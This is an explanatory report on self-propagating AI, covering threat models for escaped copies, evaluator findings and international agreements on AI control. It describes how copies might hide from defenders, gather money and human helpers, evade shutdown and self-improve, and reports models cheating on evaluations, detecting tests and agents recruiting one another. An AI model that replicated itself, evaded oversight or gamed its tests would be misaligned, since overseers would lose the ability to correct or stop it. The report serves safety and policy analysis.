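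That planning would have to include how to determine who is responsible for an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise from October 2025, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. A worm that nobody is directing would make this especially difficult, since early on it could look just like the work of a hostile government.

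## From uncontrolled copies to a danger to humanity

Copies that nobody can fully remove would not by themselves end civilisation. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines more than ten years later without threatening civilisation. Anyone who thinks self-propagating AI could threaten human existence has to explain what the copies would do and why people could not recover from it.

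The worst outcome is extinction. Another existential disaster would be a lasting loss of control, in which people survive but AI systems make the most important decisions and nobody can take that power back. This goes much further than losing control of some copies, which could happen while governments, armies and power stations carry on as before. People could eventually recover from other harms, even terrible ones. Grey and Segerie's historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people. After a disaster like that, the survivors can work out what went wrong and prepare better. Nobody would have that chance after an existential disaster, which is presumably why Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

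### Copies that never go away

One argument for existential danger starts from permanence. It has three premises:

1. Once a population of copies can hide and adapt, people cannot get rid of all of it.
2. In any given year, the remaining copies have some chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
3. That chance does not fall towards zero over time.

If all three premises are true, a catastrophe will eventually happen. The first is plausible, because anyone with the weights can restart a system after its last running copy is gone. But the conclusion depends heavily on the third. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year would add up to about 39% over 50 years. If the chance started at 1% but better defences halved it every two years, the total would be only about 3%, however long the copies survived.

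A model that never changed would probably become less dangerous over time, as defenders got better software and fixed the flaws it relied on. Permanent copies would be much more worrying if they also improved, either because selection favoured the better ones or because they deliberately made themselves more capable.

### Selection for copies that spread

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argues that natural selection among AI systems will tend to favour selfish traits. Natural selection acts on any population, living or not, whose members differ, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of successors because of those traits. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions.

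*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, defines a selfish trait as one that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, intentionally or not. For example, an AI system might help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. That counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

For escaped copies, the argument implies that their makers' wishes stop mattering, because whatever the first copy was like, the later population will consist mostly of the variants that spread best and survive longest. Suppose all copies reproduce at the same rate, and defenders remove 15% of ordinary copies a day but only 5% of those that happen to hide better. The defenders' own work then increases the ratio of good hiders to ordinary copies by a factor of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, every day, without anyone having to intend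 it. If one copy in a thousand is a good hider at the start, half of them will be after about two months.

The calculation assumes that some copies are already better at hiding and that their successors inherit the trait. If all the copies have the same weights, selection can act only on differences in their harness, their instructions and, as in Anthropic's experiments with small models, the notes they leave for their successors. People might also add variation by releasing several different models or retraining one. Selection could therefore begin, but its effects would at first be limited to what notes and instructions can change.

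Hendrycks was writing mainly about AI systems that companies choose to deploy. People do much of the selecting there, and they could favour obedient systems, much as breeders favoured tame dogs, although Hendrycks expects competition between companies to work against this. Nobody would be selecting escaped copies for obedience, so in that respect the argument applies more strongly to them.

However, selection for spreading does not necessarily favor copies that try to seize power. A copy that damages its host or draws attention is more likely to lose its machine, so as long as defenders are strong, the surviving copies should be the ones that stay hidden. Those copies would be hard to eradicate, which supports the first premise of the permanence argument, but that doesn't explain why they would disempower anyone. Selection would favor seizing power if it worked better than hiding, which seems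 likely only if the copies were already strong enough to win.

### Money, computing power and human helpers

A large population of copies might become powerful by gathering resources. To do so, the copies would have to get more money than they cost to run, turn it into computing power and human labour, and eventually gather enough of both to resist governments.

METR estimated in 2024 that AI agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year from fraud, which gives some support to the first two assumptions. The third requires far more money. The US federal government spends $500 million roughly every 40 minutes. Criminal organisations have earned billions of dollars without taking over the world, partly because they become easier to notice as they grow. An AI population would have to keep growing long after police forces and intelligence agencies had made it a priority.

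Human helpers would let the copies do things that software cannot do alone, such as signing for a delivery or opening a bank account in person. Finding helpers may not be very hard. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for her part in a scheme that got North Korean IT workers jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept laptops at her home so that the workers could pose as Americans. An AI system could hire people in a similar way, and they might never learn who was paying them. Others might help knowingly, out of sympathy or for the spectacle, as with ChaosGPT.

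But the Arizona scheme also ended in a prosecution. Investigators can find and question human helpers, any of whom may give the operation away. Money and helpers would make an AI population much more capable than a botnet, but with those alone it would resemble a large criminal organisation that is unusually hard to stop.

### Infrastructure and biological weapons

The copies could cause mass death most directly through an attack. They would need the skill to carry one out or help someone else do so, and something would have to lead them to use that skill. An existential catastrophe would also require damage that humanity could not recover from.

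The first condition no longer looks remote, at least for the best models. OpenAI rates its model GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to ratings quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI can monitor GPT-6.2 Astra and block misuse, but a self-propagating system of similar ability would have no such supervision. Supervision can also fail. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automatic safeguards relating to chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report.

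Attacks on infrastructure can do great damage, but people have so far recovered from them. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Simultaneous attacks on many countries would be far worse, especially if they destroyed equipment that takes months to replace. But the copies need electricity and network connections, so a system trying to survive would have a strong reason not to attack the grid. A person who released it as a weapon might not care whether it survived.

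A disease would kill people without damaging the computers the copies run on. But making one would take materials and laboratory work, so the copies would need human accomplices or automated laboratories. Killing everyone is also much harder than starting a terrible pandemic, because some people live in isolated places and others would take shelter. If everyone did die, power stations and chip factories would soon stop, so an AI system would need robots able to run and repair much of the world's industry to survive.

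This argument is therefore much stronger for a catastrophe than for extinction, and the motive would most likely come from a human attacker. An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American about the incidents of 2026 also thought the more immediate danger was people deliberately giving capable agents the tools and access to cause harm.

### Improvement beyond correction

The fifth argument combines self-propagation with recursive self-improvement. If escaped copies could do AI research, they might improve themselves until people could no longer stop or correct them. This would answer the objection that a fixed model falls behind. It would also strengthen the other arguments, because more capable copies would be better at hiding, making money and planning attacks.

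There is now fairly strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research. After an 11-week study, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

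All of this happened inside a company with human researchers and enormous computing power. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Self-reports like these are unreliable, and the model was new. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the fact that progress only doubled suggests that research also depends on things a better assistant does not supply.

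One of those is probably computing power for experiments, which escaped copies would struggle to obtain. Leading AI companies use clusters of more than 100,000 advanced processors. Even $100 million in stolen money would rent fewer than 6,000 older processors for a year. The copies could partly compensate by using published research and newly released open-weight models, but everyone else could use these too. To reach a point where people could no longer correct them, the copies would have to improve faster than the companies and governments trying to stop them, with a small fraction of the resources.

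This is a serious weakness in the argument as it applies to copies scattered across the internet, but much less of one for an AI system still inside an AI company, where the processors are.

### A costly nuisance

Some AI safety researchers who take other dangers from AI very seriously think self-propagation is overrated as a danger. They expect the first systems to spread to be weak ones, because those are the easiest to run on poor hardware and the easiest for criminals to obtain. The copies would have to keep hiding from companies, banks and police, which would use stronger models to look for them. They would also have to compete with legal AI services for much of their income. The harm would resemble that of today's malware, with stolen money, disrupted services and constant repairs.

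Such a nuisance could be very expensive. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a US government estimate. A worm that kept finding new ways into computers might force companies to rebuild their systems repeatedly and make people doubt that online banking was safe. That would be a disaster for the internet, but it wouldn't threaten human survival.

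METR has found some evidence for this view. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that success was easy to verify. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary, which are the abilities AI copies would need most if people were trying to find them and shut them down.

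The weak point is the assumption that defenders will have the stronger AI and will use it in time. A hospital with one overworked technician gains little from a strong security model that it hasn't put to use. The strongest models might also be stolen or escape on their own. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, under current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments. If a leading model's weights escaped, the copies would start out as capable as the defenders' best models.

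Worms built on the small open-weight models used in experiments so far seem most likely to be a costly nuisance. This prediction is less certain for copies of a future model that can plan for months and hide well, because hardly any experience with malware to date involves such an attacker.

### A hostile system that stays where it is

Another reason to doubt that self-propagation is the main danger is that a capable AI system with hostile goals might do better by staying inside the organisation that runs it. There it already has computing power, trusted access and people who depend on its work, while a copy on a stolen server has very little of these.

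Anthropic considered nine such possibilities in a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Only one involves the model copying itself out of the company and operating independently. In another, it runs without permission on the company's own computers. The rest include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, hiding flaws in code to help later models, and influencing decisions inside major governments. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low for all nine.

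The July 2026 incident at OpenAI makes this view more plausible, because the agents recruited one another from runs the company had already started.

An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without spreading itself, and a rule that prevented self-propagation would leave some of the most serious dangers in place. But the ability to spread could make those dangers worse, because a company that discovers sabotage cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. A hostile system might do most of its damage from inside the company and keep copies elsewhere in case the company shuts it down.

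### What evaluators have concluded

Throughout 2025, METR treated rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It defined rogue replication as the ability to acquire and keep the resources needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR judged it very unlikely that further incremental development would produce either precursor without a dramatic break in the trend.

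The judgement relied heavily on a measure called the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. In November 2025 METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and projected an upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication, because a system that hides from police and fraud investigators must be reliable in messy conditions. At the time, agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

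That reasoning was sound for 2025 but is now out of date. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The lower figure is within the range METR had projected, while the higher one is about 20 times the top of that range. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

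Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR looked for "rogue deployments", sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined attempt to shut it down. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

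This is more worrying than the 2025 judgement, but the two are not directly comparable. A rogue deployment can stay on a company's own computers, where the company can cut the power, while rogue replication means surviving independently. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The first exercise was limited as an independent check because the companies could withdraw without METR telling anyone, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

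In November 2026 METR published a newer judgement on the other precursor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had become a little less confident about its models' behaviour, and in August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

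The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, gives a wider view of expert opinion. Its February 2026 edition found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The report also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. OpenAI has since found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The report's assessment of what AI systems can do is now out of date, because it came before the July incidents and the experiments in which whole copies spread from server to server.

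### Why estimates differ so much

People who have read the same evidence can still reach very different estimates. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose self-propagation leads to an existential catastrophe only if five things happen:

1. An AI system starts spreading without permission.
2. Its copies multiply faster than people remove them.
3. They survive a determined attempt to shut them down.
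4. They gain the means to do harm on a vast scale.
5. They use those means, and humanity never recovers.

If someone gives each of the five conditions a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 90% each, it is about 59%, and at 20% each, about 0.03%. These examples are not forecasts, but they show how moderate disagreements about each step can become enormous ones about the result.

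The conditions are also not independent. An AI system clever enough to survive a worldwide shutdown attempt would probably be good at making money and planning attacks too. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case each condition has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each condition then has a 50% chance on average. The chance that all five happen is about 30%, because they tend to happen together. Multiplying the five averages would give only 3%.

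The number of steps also affects the result. Splitting the same story into ten conditions and giving each a 50% chance brings the result down to 0.1%, although nothing about the world has changed. Someone who wants a particular number can therefore lower the estimate by adding steps or raise it by describing the whole sequence as a single plausible event. The calculation also covers only one route, so it leaves out a hostile system that never spreads.

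The answer also depends on which outcome the last condition describes. If it required only serious harm that people could recover from, such as a worm shutting down hospitals in several countries, it would be much more likely to be met. The fourth condition would also be easier to meet, and the third might not be necessary, because a worm can do that much damage before anyone removes it. The last condition would be less likely to be met for extinction than for a lasting loss of control, because the copies would have to kill everyone, not just gain lasting power over them.

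## What international bodies and governments have agreed

No treaty deals with self-propagating AI. Governments have signed several non-binding statements about advanced AI, and scientists and campaigners have published others. Scientists wrote the most direct text on self-replication. Groups of governments mentioned self-replication in October 2023 and May 2024, before the Fudan team reported that AI systems could copy themselves. The evidence has become much stronger since then, but the joint statements of autumn 2026 are about human control or AI risk in general.

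| Text | Who issued it | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Seven governments and the EU | Named as a risk for developers to watch |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Named as a possible source of severe risk |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A Chinese standards committee | Named as a future possibility |
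| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | National leaders and the European Commission | Not named |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and AI companies | Not named in the published summary, which covers loss of control |
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados | Not named in reports of it, which describe AI risk in general |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Scientists and policy experts | Named as a red line |
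| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Prominent individuals and organisations | Suggested as an example |
| Statement on recursive self-improvement, September 2026 | Campaign groups | Not named |

The United States and China also discussed AI twice in autumn 2026, and neither government's public account of the talks seems to mention self-replication.

### Scientists and campaigners

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The second, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, led to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first of its five red lines is that AI systems should not be "able to copy or improve" themselves unless a human explicitly approves and helps. This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater capability. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports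 that 24 experts signed. They included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and some British government officials.

The wording is very broad in some ways. It rules out the ability itself, and it requires assistance as well as approval, so an agent that could copy itself without help would break the rule even with its operator's full permission. But the wording doesn't cover what happened in Anthropic's replication test, where GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model on each device, which is neither an exact copy nor a system of similar ability.

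The signatories also proposed ways to enforce their red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules met a common standard. On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Their response is encouraging but weak evidence of what China would accept in a negotiation.

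A later IDAIS statement from Venice, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that they would not cross red lines like the ones from Beijing. The World Economic Forum (2025), which brings together business and political leaders, gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that a red line should rule out. This is much narrower than the Beijing rule because it forbids replicating without permission, not the ability to replicate.

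The Global Call for AI Red Lines has far more supporters but is much less specific. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to reach a political agreement on AI red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, signed as an organisation.

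The call does not name self-replication. Its organisers say the campaign does not endorse any specific red lines, and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. The encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* lists autonomous replication among the examples the organisers offer. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to collect signatures from people with different worries, such as killer robots, mass surveillance or children's safety. It also means that the 300 signatures do not show support for a ban on self-replication. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement the campaigners asked for.

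A year after the launch, two of the organisations behind it, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, returned to the UN with a narrower demand. On 24 September, they and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), in which they ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set and judge their own limits, and the signatories want a common threshold that independent experts can verify. They also want an authority that can enforce safety rules, auditors who can choose what to test and publish what they find, and an international capacity to respond to crises, including "appropriate shutdown mechanisms".

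Four days later the statement had the support of 22 organisations and nine individuals, including Steve Omohundro, who had described a chess robot that copies itself in order to win. The Future of Life Institute also signed. The institute's 2017 Asilomar principles covered self-improvement and self-replication together, but the 2026 statement mentions only self-improvement. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), also mentions only self-improvement. He calls for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

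The campaigners do not explain why they left out replication. They may consider self-improvement more urgent, since AI companies are openly working on it, while no company advertises a model that spreads by itself. A limit on self-improvement would do little to stop worms like those in the experiments so far, which ran on open-weight models that did not need to improve.

### What governments wrote in 2023 and 2024

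The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, brought self-replication into joint government texts in October 2023, when it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists risks that developers should look for, including the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models.

The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 produced two main documents, which both appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which supports safe AI in general terms and does not mention replication. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. They recognised that severe risks could come from an AI system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their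 examples included deception, getting around safeguards, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

The ministers covered propensity as well as capability, which the Beijing scientists had not done so clearly. They also treated replication as one way of escaping oversight, so copying with human approval would not count. Their text is otherwise much weaker than the scientists'. They forbade nothing, said only that severe risks "could be posed", and noted the need for more data on highly capable agents. This fairly described the evidence at the time, since agents had mostly failed in the main published tests.

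The signatories include the United States, Britain, France and Japan, as well as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The practical part of the statement was a plan to define the capabilities that would make a model too risky without extra safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, and gave autonomous replication as an example of what the thresholds might cover. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in February 2025.

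France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and focused instead on innovation and investment. RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants who wanted to present company safety frameworks had to arrange their own events in hotels around the city. When a draft of the summit's statement leaked, the campaigner Andrea Miotti complained in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) that it said "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent AI.

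Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported that sixty-one countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed the final declaration on AI at the Paris summit. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, warned against regulation that would hold the technology back. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

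The thresholds never became a common international standard. In September 2026, campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations on them.

### China's framework

China did not join the Seoul statement, but it has identified the same danger. In September 2025, a national standards committee working under China's internet regulator published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, obtain outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The first version, from September 2024, had a similar warning. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

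The framework is guidance for Chinese developers and regulators, not an international commitment. It does not forbid self-replication or set penalties, and it treats the danger as a future one, although Chinese researchers at Fudan had already reported that their agents could copy themselves. Still, it is evidence that Western governments are not alone in taking the possibility seriously. The United States signed the Seoul text under President Biden, so Washington and Beijing have both acknowledged the risk in writing, which could give negotiators a starting point.

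### The autumn of 2026

The incidents of July 2026 put loss of control back at the top of the diplomatic agenda. On 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

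Finland and Norway led the season's first joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

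The leaders mentioned AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, but not systems that copy themselves. The call also does not define the thresholds or create an agency or testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. A future institution could choose self-replication as one of its thresholds, but the text does not require this. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

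On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the council's presidency, called the meeting. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of international standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also warned of losing control of advanced models, but the measures he proposed were common tests, verification and incident reporting. The meeting was a briefing and mainly showed how far apart the United States and most other speakers were.

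#### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron convened a meeting of governments and AI companies that ended with the Paris Call for AI Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a summary from the French presidency, gives the fullest account of the call. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework would focus especially on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of human control over AI systems. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results and to warn one another early about serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

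Developers promised, among other things, to let qualified outside experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways to interrupt them. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

Only part of this would help against self-propagating AI. A developer's mechanism for interrupting a model would not stop copies running on other people's machines. Early warnings would be more useful, because copies are easiest to remove while there are few of them. Clear rules on cross-border liability could also help. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, a single chain of copies passed through four countries in under three hours. A real case would leave victims unsure whom to sue and in which country.

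The French summary does not mention self-replication. Evaluators who test for loss of control could still choose to include it, as the UK AI Security Institute did with RepliBench.

The Paris Call is a set of promises. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and he argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to sell in signatories' markets, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. The Beijing scientists had proposed a similar use of market access in 2024. Macron's idea is only a suggestion so far, but the Paris Call would have real force if a large market such as the EU adopted it.

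#### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have mostly dealt with each other directly. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The US then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal.

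Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China repeated in its account that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

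The talks produced less text than the Paris Call, but the incident channel may be more useful against self-propagating AI. It could help governments tell a worm that nobody directs from an attack by a hostile state. An American official who can quickly ask a Chinese counterpart whether China is responsible is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country. The channel will help only if each side believes the other's answers, and nobody outside the two governments knows yet how it would work in an emergency.

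#### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include coordinated testing, minimum rules on transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. None of the reported elements deals specifically with self-replication.

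The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal by the hosts and found no evidence that the US or China had committed to anything. The US had planned to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were due to attend.

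Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to turn the proposal into a process. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres plans to recommend that his successor pay special attention to controlling AI.

### Who holds back, and why

The American government has objected most openly to global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. He also promised to watch the technology closely. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios wanted each government to build its own expertise and institutions and to cooperate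 by sharing what works.

Part of the motive is economic. In Paris in 2025, Vance said that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if governments stopped its creators from taking risks. His administration also wanted to preserve the American lead. It objected to an international regulator and to regulation that slows the industry, but neither Trump nor Kratsios argued that AI systems should be free to copy themselves. The United States still takes part in international discussions. Its Treasury Secretary joined the Paris meeting in November, and the incident channel with China is a form of cooperation, though it gives no other country a vote.

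China's position is less clear. At the Security Council its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, which is close to what the Finnish and Norwegian signatories want. Yet China was not among the first countries to sign their call, probably because it prefers bodies in which every state has a seat to coalitions that Western governments organise. It did sign the 2025 Paris declaration, at a summit that India co-chaired and where risk was hardly on the agenda. Rivalry with the United States matters too, since neither country wants to accept limits that the other might evade.

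Governments that support safety rules also disagree about how uniform those rules should be. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring AI models. Macron wants independent scrutiny but also wants every region to have its own computing power and language models. He says France intends to compete to build the best ones. Britain did not join the first round of the Finnish and Norwegian call, but it joined the Paris meeting in November and promises to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

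Many developing countries have a different reason for caution. Other problems seem more pressing to them. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. She said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some developing countries had asked whether safety was "a way to prevent access". They feared something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a few states keep nuclear weapons and the rest promise not to acquire them. They wanted to discuss how AI could speed up development and who would have the computers and skills to use it.

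A strict international rule on self-replication would probably affect open-weight models most, because nobody can recall their weights once they are released. Those models are also the cheapest way for a poorer country to run AI without depending on an American company. At the Paris summit in 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for AI applications based on open-source programs, which he said would be more transparent. India had signed the Seoul text on replication nine months earlier, so it evidently saw no contradiction between the two positions. But a binding rule would force governments to decide how much openness to give up.

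Some leaders worry more about who controls AI companies than about AI escaping human control. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of racing without ethical limits and bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned the General Assembly that AI could deepen inequality. Even UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who talks about runaway AI, said in July that his biggest concern was AI in military settings. He said this before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where he asked for child-safety pledges, renewable power for data centres and money for poorer countries, according to Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026). He later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion of AI governance.

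In Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, connected the two sets of concerns. She said that small states often have no influence over rules that affect them. She agreed with an interviewer that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed an emergency switch. She wants the power to stop a model to be a condition of buying it. That would give a small country some control over a closed model it pays for, but it would not help against a worm, because nobody in Barbados would have bought the copy that attacked the bank.

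Rich and poor countries are only partly divided, and the divide may be narrowing. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, which states that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI. Dwan sees a growing consensus that governments need to discuss safety.

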